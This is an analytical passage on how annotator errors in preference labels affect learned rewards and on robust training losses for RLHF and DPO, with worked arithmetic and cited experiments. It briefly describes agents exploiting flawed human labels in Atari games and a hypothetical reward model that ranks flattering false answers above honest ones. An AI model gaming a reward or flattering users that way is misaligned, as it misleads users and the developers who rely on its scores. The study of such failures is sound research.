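To measure how the error rate changes with the gap, researchers would need pairs whose gap they know, ranging from near-ties to comparisons that nobody could honestly get wrong. A simulator can supply such pairs for clips of behaviour, provided that the reward depends only on what the viewer can see. For text, researchers could damage a good answer in stages, inserting one false claim, then three, then ten, and finally replacing it with gibberish. They would know the order of these versions but not the size of each gap in units of reward. The order is enough to look for a floor, where the error rate stops falling as the damage increases.

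Ghafouri and colleagues have used part of this design. They showed people pairs of prompts whose order of harmfulness was known, and counted a "direction violation" when someone rated the more harmful prompt at least 15 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. They take such violations as a sign that the person was not engaging with the content, but someone who slipped or had the scale backwards would also produce them.

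Asking each question twice, with the responses swapped the second time, would help to separate these causes, because reversals recur and slips rarely do. Written explanations, such as the one or two sentences that Wang and colleagues required for each choice, would also help. If an explanation praises the response that the annotator rejected, the likely cause is a slip.

The experiment would need many obvious comparisons per annotator, because someone who makes no errors in 300 could still have an error floor of 1%. Researchers should mix these pairs into ordinary work at ordinary pay so that annotators don't become unusually careful. They could then fit models with and without a floor to each annotator's answers, and repeat the fits after adding even easier pairs. Adding those pairs should lower the estimated floor unless it is real.

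Comparable data on text or clips of behaviour are hard to find. The rotated-bars task comes closest, with known gaps and about 1,270 choices per person. Xing's analysis fits a curve without a floor on the error rate, but the data are public, so somebody could add one. For the least precise participant, a gap of three steps is too narrow to reveal a floor, because the plain curve already predicts errors on 21% of such comparisons. For the most precise, it predicts about one error in 3,300, so even two or three errors at that gap would suggest lapses or slips.

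## What each kind of error does to the learned reward

The plain Bradley-Terry formula has no error floor, so training can fit wrong answers on very clear pairs only by moving the two scores closer together.

### How far apart the scores end up

Suppose many annotators label the same pair, one item is so much better that nobody misjudges it, and slips reverse a share ε of the labels. Let d be the amount by which the reward model scores the better item higher. The average loss is

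−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

It is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals the share of correct labels, 1 − ε, which happens at

d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

This fitted gap is 2.94 for a flip rate of 5% and 2.20 for 10%. The formula does not include the true gap, so an answer that is far better than its rival gets the same fitted gap as one that is only clearly better.

Annotators also make judgment errors on closer pairs. The table gives the fitted gap when they judge with β = 1 and then reverse a share of their answers.

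| True gap | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.90 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.94 | 2.20 |

These figures apply only if the model can fit each pair separately, but a reward model gives each item one score, so the gaps have to add up. Suppose A is better than B by 4, B is better than C by 4, and annotators reverse 5% of their answers. Fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 2.65 for each step and 2.94 for A against C, much less than the sum of the two steps. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit with one score per item is 2.16 per step and 4.32 overall. The wrong answers on A against C, the clearest pair, have also shrunk the gaps on the two closer pairs.

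### One wrong label on a clear pair

The gradient of the loss determines how much a single label moves the scores. Suppose the model scores the better item 6 points higher, and the next label is wrong. The loss is log(1 + e⁶), or 6.0, and the gradient is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. A correct label at the same point has a gradient of only 0.0025, so it takes about 400 correct labels to balance the wrong one. If the gap is only 0.5 points, fewer than two correct labels balance a wrong one.

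If the formula included a lapse rate of 10%, the same wrong label would have a loss of 2.95 and a gradient of about 0.04. Roughly 18 correct labels would balance it.

Most pairs in real datasets have only one label, so the balancing labels must come from similar pairs, whose scores depend on the same network weights.

### The right order with the wrong sizes

Random flips shrink the fitted gaps but do not change their sign as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. The model still ranks every pair correctly with enough labels, but it needs more of them. For close pairs, the same certainty about the order takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.56 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 4 times as many at 25%.

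If a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers, only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the size of the scores matters too. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that always earns 3 and a gamble that earns 8 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better because it earns 4 on average. If annotators compared each outcome only with earning nothing, and reversed 5% of their answers, the model would score earning 3 at 2.28 and earning 8 at 2.94. The gamble would then average 1.47, and the agent would choose the safe action, even though the model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

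Rescaling the scores would not fix this. It can undo a uniform shrinkage, but flips compress wide gaps more than narrow ones.

### A different order

Misunderstandings do not average out in the same way. If all annotators judge by the same mistaken reward r′, the model learns r′, and more labels only bring its scores closer to r′.

When only some annotators misunderstand, the outcome depends on how strongly they prefer the wrong item. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 4.5 on accuracy but loses by 4 on style, so A is better by 0.5 overall. Annotators who consider both choose A 62% of the time, while those who consider only style choose it 2% of the time. If just over a fifth of annotators consider only style, most labels favour B and the model learns the wrong order. A minority can therefore reverse the learned order on pairs where the careful annotators are nearly indifferent. Random flips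 cannot do this unless they affect more than half the labels.

### Both kinds of error in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, code labelled the clips by the game's true score. In others, contractors supplied up to 6,800 labels per game.

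The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. To measure the effect, the researchers used code to mislabel pairs at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. The game was probably so sensitive because most pairs of its clips contain no points, so few comparisons carry information and each wrong label has fewer correct ones to balance it.

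Ibarz and colleagues kept the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had used, so this was not a test of the plain Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model without that allowance might have performed less well.

The contractors' labels worked about as well as the code's in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In all three games, the contractors consistently applied a different criterion from the game's.

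A different criterion can sometimes help. In Beamrider, the contractors' labels worked better than the code's, perhaps because they rewarded useful steps towards a high score. The different criterion also doesn't explain the whole shortfall in other games, since the Pong agent improved markedly when it had more human labels. Each game had only one run per setting with human labels. If the researchers counted every label that contradicted the score as a mistake, the 5–10% error rate includes some of these deliberate choices.

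### Simulated annotators for robots

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a simulated annotator that handles each pair of clips in four steps:

1. If both clips earn too little reward, skip the pair.
2. If their rewards are nearly equal, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose a clip by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the option of giving more weight to the end of each clip.
4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

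The last two steps together can produce an error curve with a floor, but the researchers changed only one setting at a time. One annotator judged perfectly, then reversed 10% of its answers. Another followed the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 and no reversals. The researchers trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each, and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss for the reward models.

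Both training methods they tested did fairly well with correct labels but "often suffer from poor performance" with either kind of error. The plain loss assumes exactly the errors that the second annotator made, so matching the loss to the noise does not guarantee good results. Unclear labels still contain less information than clear ones. These results cannot be used to rank the two kinds of error, because β = 1 produces a different error rate in each task, depending on the size of the reward gaps.

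Bradley-Terry errors have one advantage. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a perfect annotator gives the same label when comparing a reward of 10 with 11 as when comparing 10 with 100. If annotators err more often on the first pair, the model can learn from the error rates which gap is wider. If an annotator errs on 10% of pairs regardless of the gap, the error rate carries no information about the gap's size.

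### How much ten points of noise costs

The headline figure from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, is that ten more percentage points of wrong labels can cost 30 points of performance. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. A larger reward model stood in for the truth, which let them add errors of three kinds:

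- a constant flip rate;
- errors that follow the Bradley-Terry rule;
- bell-curve errors in the score of each response, as in Thurstone's account.

They tuned each kind of error to produce the same overall error rates, from 5% to 50%, and measured how often the trained model's output beat the starting model's.

Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. The losses of 20 to 30 points came only above 40%, and even at 45% noise the trained model won more than half the time. Much of the acceleration in losses comes from how noise shrinks the majority of correct labels. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels cuts the surplus of correct over wrong labels from 80 points to 60, a loss of a quarter, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of the remaining 20 points.

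At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. That seems to conflict with the arithmetic of clear pairs and with the experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, in which uniform errors did much more damage than the other kind. One explanation is that the data contained few clear pairs. Gao and colleagues paired random responses from a single model, and on the conversations, the Bradley-Terry error rate reached 30% at a temperature of 1.06. A pair has that error rate when its gap is only about 0.9. If most pairs are close, most errors fall on close pairs whichever curve the researchers use. The win rate also depends only on which response is better, so it would not reflect distortions in the size of the scores.

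### More comparisons can make up for random errors

A model can learn even when gap-dependent noise is very common. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models on these labels. From up to 8,192 responses, they took the one each small model scored highest and scored it with the large model. In one version, they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry rule, which changed 33.6% of them.

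With exact labels, the best gain in reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, it followed this curve a little less closely. For the smallest model, the curve explained about 95% of the variation with noisy labels, compared with 99% with exact labels. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The gains could still differ in size even though they grew in the same pattern, and the researchers did not test a constant flip rate.

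This slow growth helps explain why large datasets tolerate random errors. On close pairs, a flip rate of 25% loses about as much information as discarding three quarters of the labels, but cutting 100,000 comparisons to 25,000 lowers √(log M) by only 6%. The same cut from 2,000 to 500 lowers it by about 10%, and a task with few informative comparisons can tolerate even less loss.

### Random answers on a seven-point scale

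More recently, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested errors that are closer to lapses than to flips. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the HelpSteer2 data, whose labels run from −3 to 3, after replacing some labels with random points on the scale. Three of the seven points favour the wrong response and one is a tie, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of all labels and turns about 4% into ties.

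They scored the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks of comparisons with a known better answer. Chat and Chat Hard are two of RewardBench's categories, and the comparisons in Chat Hard are harder to get right.

| Labels replaced | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat Hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
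| 50% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

Replacing half the labels lowered the score by about 5 points on Chat and 9 on Chat Hard. One would expect this if random errors first upset the order of items that are hard to tell apart. The 3.9-point drop on RewardBench when 25% of the labels were replaced may be partly chance. In a companion test, the researchers moved labels one step up or down. The average was 80.8% when they moved three quarters of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of about four points between runs are probably not meaningful.

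Afsharrad and colleagues present that companion test as evidence of robustness to annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference. It doesn't test robustness to annotators who pick the wrong winner, because moving a label one step on a scale with a zero can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Their model is also trained to predict all seven levels, so plain Bradley-Terry training might respond differently.

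### Margins shrink while accuracy holds

Wu tested the plain formula on the full Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 training pairs. He reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. On 8,552 unaltered test pairs, he measured the models' accuracy and the average margin by which they scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

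According to curves fitted to these results, the margin halved at 16.3% corruption in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The smaller model lost 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where its accuracy was no better than chance. The share of correct answers it gave with high confidence also fell, from 39% to almost nothing, while confident wrong answers did not become more common.

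The arithmetic predicts this pattern, since random errors shrink the gaps before they change the order. But the larger model's halving point of 32.6% is surprisingly high. A fully fitted model should lose at least half its margin by 25% corruption, whatever the true gaps, so the higher figure must partly reflect how far training had progressed or how well the curve fitted the data.

Wu warns that developers could miss serious corruption because accuracy stays steady. Whether the lost margin matters depends on how they use the scores. He tested one use by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model select the response it scored highest. A model trained on the original labels then judged the selections. Selecting with a clean model improved the average judge score by 0.335, and the improvement shrank as corruption increased, reaching zero at 50%. No method could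 learn anything from labels reversed half the time, so the result at 50% only checks the set-up. The comparison also favours the clean model because it shares its training data with the judge.

Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so the models' losses in this test came from changes in order, which average accuracy can hide. With 10% corruption, the smaller model changed its preference on 11% of test pairs but lost less than a point of accuracy. Many of the changes from right to wrong must have been offset by changes from wrong to right. Wu would probably have seen some changes even after training a second model on clean labels.

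As the labels became noisier, the correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Even the model trained on coin flips tended to rank responses by length, which it cannot have learned from the labels. When labels contain little information, the network's own tendencies have more influence on its scores. This may also explain why the model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained entirely on random labels still got 66.8% of RewardBench's reasoning comparisons right.

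### Is it worse to reverse close pairs or clear ones?

In another experiment, Wu reversed every label in either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, reversing the small-margin pairs changed 40% of preferences on the test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs.

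Reversed labels seem to do more harm on clear pairs than on close ones. Suppose a close pair has a gap of 0.5 and a clear pair has a gap of 4. Annotators with β = 1 label the close pair correctly 62% of the time, so reversing their labels leaves 38% correct and a fitted gap of −0.5. On the clear pair, the share of correct labels drops from 98% to 2%, and the fitted gap becomes −4. Someone who trusted the fitted scores would lose 0.5 on the close pair and 4 on the clear one.

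Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. This is true of correct labels, but Wu reversed the labels on clear pairs. Once a model has learned a gap of 4, another correct label has a gradient of 0.02, compared with 0.38 at a gap of 0.5, so deleting the labels on clear pairs late in training would change little. A reversed label at a gap of 4, however, has a gradient of 0.98.

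The result may depend on what "margin" means, which Wu does not state for this experiment. It could be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, according to a model trained on clean labels. Such a model agrees with only about two thirds of the labels, so most of the smallest margins would be negative, and reversing those labels would bring the data closer to the model's judgments. It could also be the absolute value of that difference. The smallest margins would then belong to pairs that are nearly toss-ups, whose labels are about half right before and after a reversal. Neither definition explains why reversing these pairs would be so destructive. An accidental sort in the opposite direction would explain it, but the published description is too brief to check this.

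Another possible explanation is that all pairs share the same network, so close pairs taught it subtle distinctions that it used everywhere. Reversing 30% of the training pairs changed 40% of preferences in the test, so the damage did spread. For now, though, the experiment is only weak evidence that errors on close pairs are more harmful.

It also has little bearing on slips and lapses. If annotators reverse 5% of their answers regardless of the gap, the wrong labels among the clearest 30% of pairs make up 1.5% of the dataset, and correct labels in that group outnumber them 19 to 1. Wu reversed every label in the group, twenty times as many, so no correct labels remained to outweigh the wrong ones. His experiment more closely resembles a misunderstanding that affects one type of pair.

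### The same error rate with different results

Some of the disagreement about how well reward models tolerate errors comes from differences in the labels that researchers treat as clean. Wu added errors to the Anthropic data, which probably contained many already. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 16.3% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to about 33%. Gao and colleagues started from labels that matched their standard exactly, so 16% noise left only 16% of their labels wrong.

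The effect of errors on the learned reward depends on whether they form a pattern, even when the same share of labels is wrong. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers flatter the user with false claims, and one group of annotators always prefers these answers to honest ones but otherwise labels perfectly. Exactly one of the two answers is flattering in 9.5% of random pairs, so 9.5% of this group's labels are wrong. A second group reverses 9.5% of labels at random.

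With enough data, the second group's reward model ranks every pair correctly, while the first group's model puts every flattering answer above every honest one. If a developer uses the first group's model to choose the best of four answers, it picks a flattering one 19% of the time. With 64 answers, that rises to 96%, because nearly every set of 64 contains at least one flattering answer.

If the developer tested each model on new labels from its own annotators, the worse model would score higher. The model that prefers flattery would agree with 100% of its annotators' labels, and the model with the correct ranking would agree with 90.5%.

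## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who expects some wrong labels can change the training loss so that a wrong answer on a clear pair does less damage. To compare the options, let z be the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is

L(z) = −log σ(z).

If the model scores the better response 6 points higher and the annotator marks the worse one as better, then z = −6.

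### The mixture loss

If annotators answer at random on a share λ of comparisons, the matching loss is the negative logarithm of the curve with a floor:

−log((1 − λ)σ(z) + λ/2).

Christiano and colleagues used this loss with λ = 0.1. It never exceeds −log(λ/2), which is 3.0 at that rate, however much higher the model scores the rejected response. A label changes the scores most when the model scores the rejected response about 1.5 points higher, and its effect fades as the gap grows beyond that, so a wrong label on a very clear pair barely changes them. But when the model is confidently wrong, correct labels barely change its scores either. If a reward model learns early to favour long answers, the clearest labels against that bias will have the least effect.

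As Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) object in *Provably Robust DPO*, this loss is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the plain loss on clean ones. Even so, Xu and colleagues prove that, given the right flip rates and enough data, the same scores minimize this loss on noisy labels and the plain loss on clean labels.

There is little evidence on how well the version with a single fixed rate works, apart from Christiano and colleagues' early experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues give the formula but do not test it.

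### Label smoothing

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, a response's score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed a variant called conservative DPO, which hedges every label:

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z).

Like the mixture loss, the smoothed loss assumes a constant flip rate, but it averages two losses instead of two probabilities. For a single label, it is lowest at a gap of z = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.94 when ε is 5%. This stops a network from widening the gap indefinitely to memorise a wrong label.

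The limit applies to correct labels too. If the model already scores the better response 6 points higher, a correct label pulls the two scores closer together. When annotators actually reverse 5% of their answers, the flips compress the fitted gap on the clearest pairs to 2.94 under the plain loss, and smoothing compresses it further to 2.25.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second loss and rescale the result:

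((1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)) / (1 − 2ε).

They prove that the average of this loss over random flips equals the plain loss on the clean label. Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε),

which is the plain loss with a bonus for agreeing with the label. At a flip rate of 5%, the bonus adds 0.056 to the pull of every label, right or wrong. Wrong labels pull slightly harder than before, but correct ones gain far more in proportion, and there are more of them.

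The bonus grows quickly as ε approaches one half, where the formula divides by zero. It adds 2 to each label's pull at a flip rate of 40% and 24.5 at 49%. Training then depends on a small difference between two large, opposing totals. Among 10,000 labels with a flip rate of 49%, the expected surplus of correct labels is 200, with a standard deviation of 100. By Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate, the method needs about 25 times as many labels at a flip rate of 40% as it would with clean data, and 2,500 times as many at 49%.

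Even at low error rates, if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in that label's favour, whether or not the label is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer has to set a similar limit or stop training before the gap grows too wide.

### One wrong label under each loss

The table shows what happens when the model scores the better response 6 points higher. The assumed flip rate is 5%, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 10%. A positive pull moves the scores towards the label, and a negative pull moves them away.

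| Loss function | Loss on a wrong label | Pull of a wrong label | Pull of a correct label | Correct labels needed to balance a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | about 400 |
| Mixture | 2.95 | 0.043 | 0.0023 | about 18 |
| Label smoothing | 5.70 | 0.948 | −0.048 | no number is enough |
| Robust DPO | 6.34 | 1.053 | 0.058 | about 18 |

The mixture loss and robust DPO reach the same balance between correct and wrong labels, the first by reducing the effect of wrong labels on training and the second by increasing the effect of correct ones. With many labels per pair, both recover the true gap if the assumed error rate is right. With one label per pair, a large network has more opportunity to memorise a wrong label under robust DPO, because this loss does not reduce that label's effect.

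*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that Dr. DPO, another variant designed for noisy labels, gives a single flipped label the same weight as plain DPO does.

To test their correction, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, then reversed 40% of the remaining labels at random. The table shows the average reward for models trained with DPO, then for models trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

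| Training | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain loss, 40% reversed | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% reversed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust loss, 40% reversed | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best both times, while smoothing helped in one case and hurt in the other. The test suits the robust loss because the flips were random and equally likely on every pair.

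### Guessing the flip rate

ε is unknown for real datasets. For the Anthropic data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. That was the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

This procedure can still work when the held-out labels contain errors. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, a model with true accuracy a agrees with a share (1 − 2ε)a + ε of them, so the more accurate model still scores higher on average. But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives little information about which error rate makes the scores the right size. A developer could instead fit the error rate together with the scores, as psychologists fit a lapse parameter, but that requires enough pairs in which one response is much better than the other.

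Overestimating the error rate is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose annotators reverse 5% of their answers and the developer has many labels for each pair. With an assumed rate of 2.5%, the mixture loss and robust DPO both fit the widest gaps at 3.6, still better than the plain loss's 2.94. With an assumed rate of 10%, they fit a true gap of 2 at 2.6, and for any true gap above 2.8 the fitted gap grows without limit. Annotators agree on those pairs more often than the assumed error rate allows, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

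### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid assuming a single flip rate. They give each label its own correction δ, which can excuse a disagreement between the label and the scores, and charge a penalty κ for each unit of it:

−log σ(z + δ) + κδ.

The best correction at each step is log(1/κ − 1) − z, or zero if that is negative, which in effect caps the pull of every label at κ. With κ = 0.1, the wrong label at z = −6 gets a correction of 8.2, which reduces its pull from 0.998 to 0.1. About 40 correct labels then balance it.

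The cap also affects honest misjudgements on close pairs. At a true gap of 1, annotators with β = 1 choose the worse response 27% of the time, and the model uses those errors to estimate how narrow the gap is. If κ = 0.1 and the pair has many labels, the method discounts so much of this evidence that the fitted gap is 3.3.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A few sabotaged labels might meet that condition, but a steady rate of slips does not. If annotators slip on 5% of labels, for example, the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the dataset.

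Their experiments include a severe test of errors on clear pairs. Using simulated robots with a known reward, they reversed the labels on the pairs with the widest gaps in each batch. When they reversed about 6% of the labels for a robot called HalfCheetah, plain training achieved 94% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and the correction achieved 90%. When they reversed a quarter of the labels, plain training fell to 9% and the correction to 21%. The correction also scored slightly higher than plain training on two other robots at that rate, but no higher than 26% on either, and the results varied widely between runs.

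The arithmetic of clear pairs predicts this collapse, but Wu found that reversing the widest-margin 30% of pairs did limited harm. The two experiments are too different to settle how much harm wrong labels on clear pairs do, though Bukharin and colleagues at least ranked their pairs by a known reward.

### Dropping and reversing suspicious labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so wrong labels often have large losses early in training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this to sort labels on clips of robot behaviour. It drops labels whose loss exceeds a moving threshold, and reverses labels that the reward model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000. If the fitted gap between two clips is 6, the reward model gives a wrong label a probability of 1 in 404, so *RIME* would usually drop it. At a fitted gap of 7, *RIME* would reverse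 the label.

The threshold is more lenient at first, since the robot's behaviour changes during training and unfamiliar clips also produce large losses. Early mistakes can still compound, because a poor reward model will discard correct labels and then train on what remains. Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict how novel each situation is, to give it a better start.

With 30% of labels reversed at random, robots trained this way pressed a button in 80% of trials, compared with 22% when the same training procedure was used without the method. On a hammering task, the figures were 58% and 9%. Without the reversal step, the success rate for pressing the button was 51%. Label smoothing helped little on either task, but the researchers' setting corresponded to a flip rate of 5%, well below the actual 30%.

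In a test of the method with human labels, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of Hopper, knowing only that the goal was to teach it backflips. Almost 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row.

That result is surprisingly good, because if 40% of the labels had been random flips, the 100 labels would have carried roughly as much information about close pairs as four clean ones. The students probably made most of their errors on pairs where the choice mattered little, or erred in a pattern that did not prevent a backflip. Either way, the result shows little about how the method handles slips.

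### Flip rates that depend on the content

Xu and colleagues, who reject a constant flip rate, turn their model of content-dependent error into a training method called FA-DPO. It uses the mixture loss with a separate flip rate for each pair:

−log((1 − εₓ)σ(z) + εₓσ(−z)).

A logistic regression estimates the error rate εₓ from features such as length, and training alternates between this regression and the language model. If the estimated rate exceeds 50%, the label counts as evidence for the response that the annotator rejected.

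Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and tested a one-billion-parameter model on clean pairs. The table shows the model's accuracy when 40% of the labels were reversed.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 98.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from how the artificial errors were made, because FA-DPO fits the same kind of rule that picked the labels to reverse. The researchers created some mismatch by giving the fitted rule only length as an input. Even so, accuracy of almost 99% with two fifths of the labels wrong suggests that the errors were very predictable. Real slips should be much harder to predict from the text. The experiment does show that correcting for a constant error rate can fail when errors are concentrated in particular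 pairs, since robust DPO did worse than chance on UltraFeedback.

### Tests on labels that nobody altered

Several studies have trained on datasets as they found them, without adding errors, and report more modest results.

On the unaltered Anthropic data, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much training improved a model's win rate against the responses that annotators had preferred. For Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved it by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. The methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2 large. But they chose the flip rate by testing robust DPO and then reused it for conservative DPO, which favours robust DPO.

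Bukharin and colleagues applied their outlier method to Anthropic's dialogue data and to OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. The method won 64.1% of the dialogue comparisons, against 59.9% for plain DPO, and 62.1% of the summary comparisons, against 57.7%. Each difference is a little under twice its standard error if the two win rates are independent. DPO with dropout, a general safeguard against overfitting, won 61.9% on dialogue, so part of the gain may have little to do with wrong labels.

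The method marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as outliers. These percentages depend on the chosen penalty, so they are not error rates. But the AI judge agreed with the marked labels less often than with the others, which suggests that the method found some errors.

A more recent comparison gives little support for label smoothing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of about two billion parameters on Unified-Feedback, a broad collection of preference data, without adding errors.

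| Base model and training pairs | Held-out accuracy, plain | Held-out accuracy, smoothed | RewardBench, plain | RewardBench, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 68.8% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 72.1% | 71.5% | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 74.5% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 77.5% | 79.2% |

Smoothing made almost no difference on held-out pairs and had mixed effects on RewardBench. Held-out accuracy did have room to improve, since Duan and colleagues' own method, which builds the reward from a small number of non-negative features, raised it by 2 to 5 points. That method mainly aims to stop the model from relying on superficial cues such as length, so these gains do not show how many labels were wrong.

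Xu and colleagues also tested FA-DPO without added label flips. On UltraFeedback, it was more accurate than plain DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but the two had nearly the same win rate. An AI system produced UltraFeedback's labels, so this result doesn't show how well FA-DPO handles human slips.

### What the labels alone cannot reveal

A loss that assumes a constant error rate suits slips and lapses, which occur for reasons unrelated to what the developer wants. Correcting a misunderstanding requires knowing which answers are right, and the labels may not contain that information.

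Annotators who judge by a reward r and reverse 40% of their answers produce the same pattern of labels as annotators who judge by −r and reverse 60%. The constant-rate methods rule out the second explanation by assuming that fewer than half the labels are reversed. If 60% of annotators have read the criterion backwards, these methods will learn the reversed criterion.

Methods that look for suspicious labels can make this worse. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot that finishes quickly to one that avoids damaging property. If only one annotator makes this mistake, their labels will look unusual. If most do, a method like RIME may drop or reverse the careful annotators' labels, since those are now the unusual ones. If everyone does, the method can't detect the mistake, because the labels fit the mistaken reward perfectly.

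Differences in taste pose a similar problem. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer detailed answers and one quarter sincerely prefer short ones. On pairs where one answer is much longer, plain training fits a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the longer answer. FA-DPO can use the difference in length to assign these pairs a flip rate of 25%. It would then treat all the minority's labels as errors, and the fitted gap would grow without limit, as if everyone preferred detail.

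The same 75:25 split could also come from annotators who all prefer detail but often click the wrong button. Any loss computed from those labels would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a second answer from the same annotators.

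## Catching errors while labels are collected

A developer can easily ask annotators for a second answer while they are still labeling, but afterwards they have usually left. Checks during collection are therefore the best chance to find out why a label is wrong, though each check reveals only certain errors.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Catch trial with an obvious answer | Lapses, slips, a reversed criterion | Subtler misreadings, such as ignoring accuracy |
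| Known-answer question on which a misreading leads to the wrong choice | That misreading, even if everyone shares it | Misreadings the developer did not think of |
| Same pair again, same annotator | Lapses and slips | Misreadings the annotator still holds |
| Same pair, several annotators | Lapses, slips, one person's misreading | Misreadings that most of them share |
| Written reason | Slips, misunderstood criteria | Flaws the annotator never noticed |
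| Comprehension test before work starts | Misread instructions or scales | Later lapses and slips |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also propose interviews and group comparisons to detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. These cost far more, and are part of a package that raises the cost of annotation by at least half.

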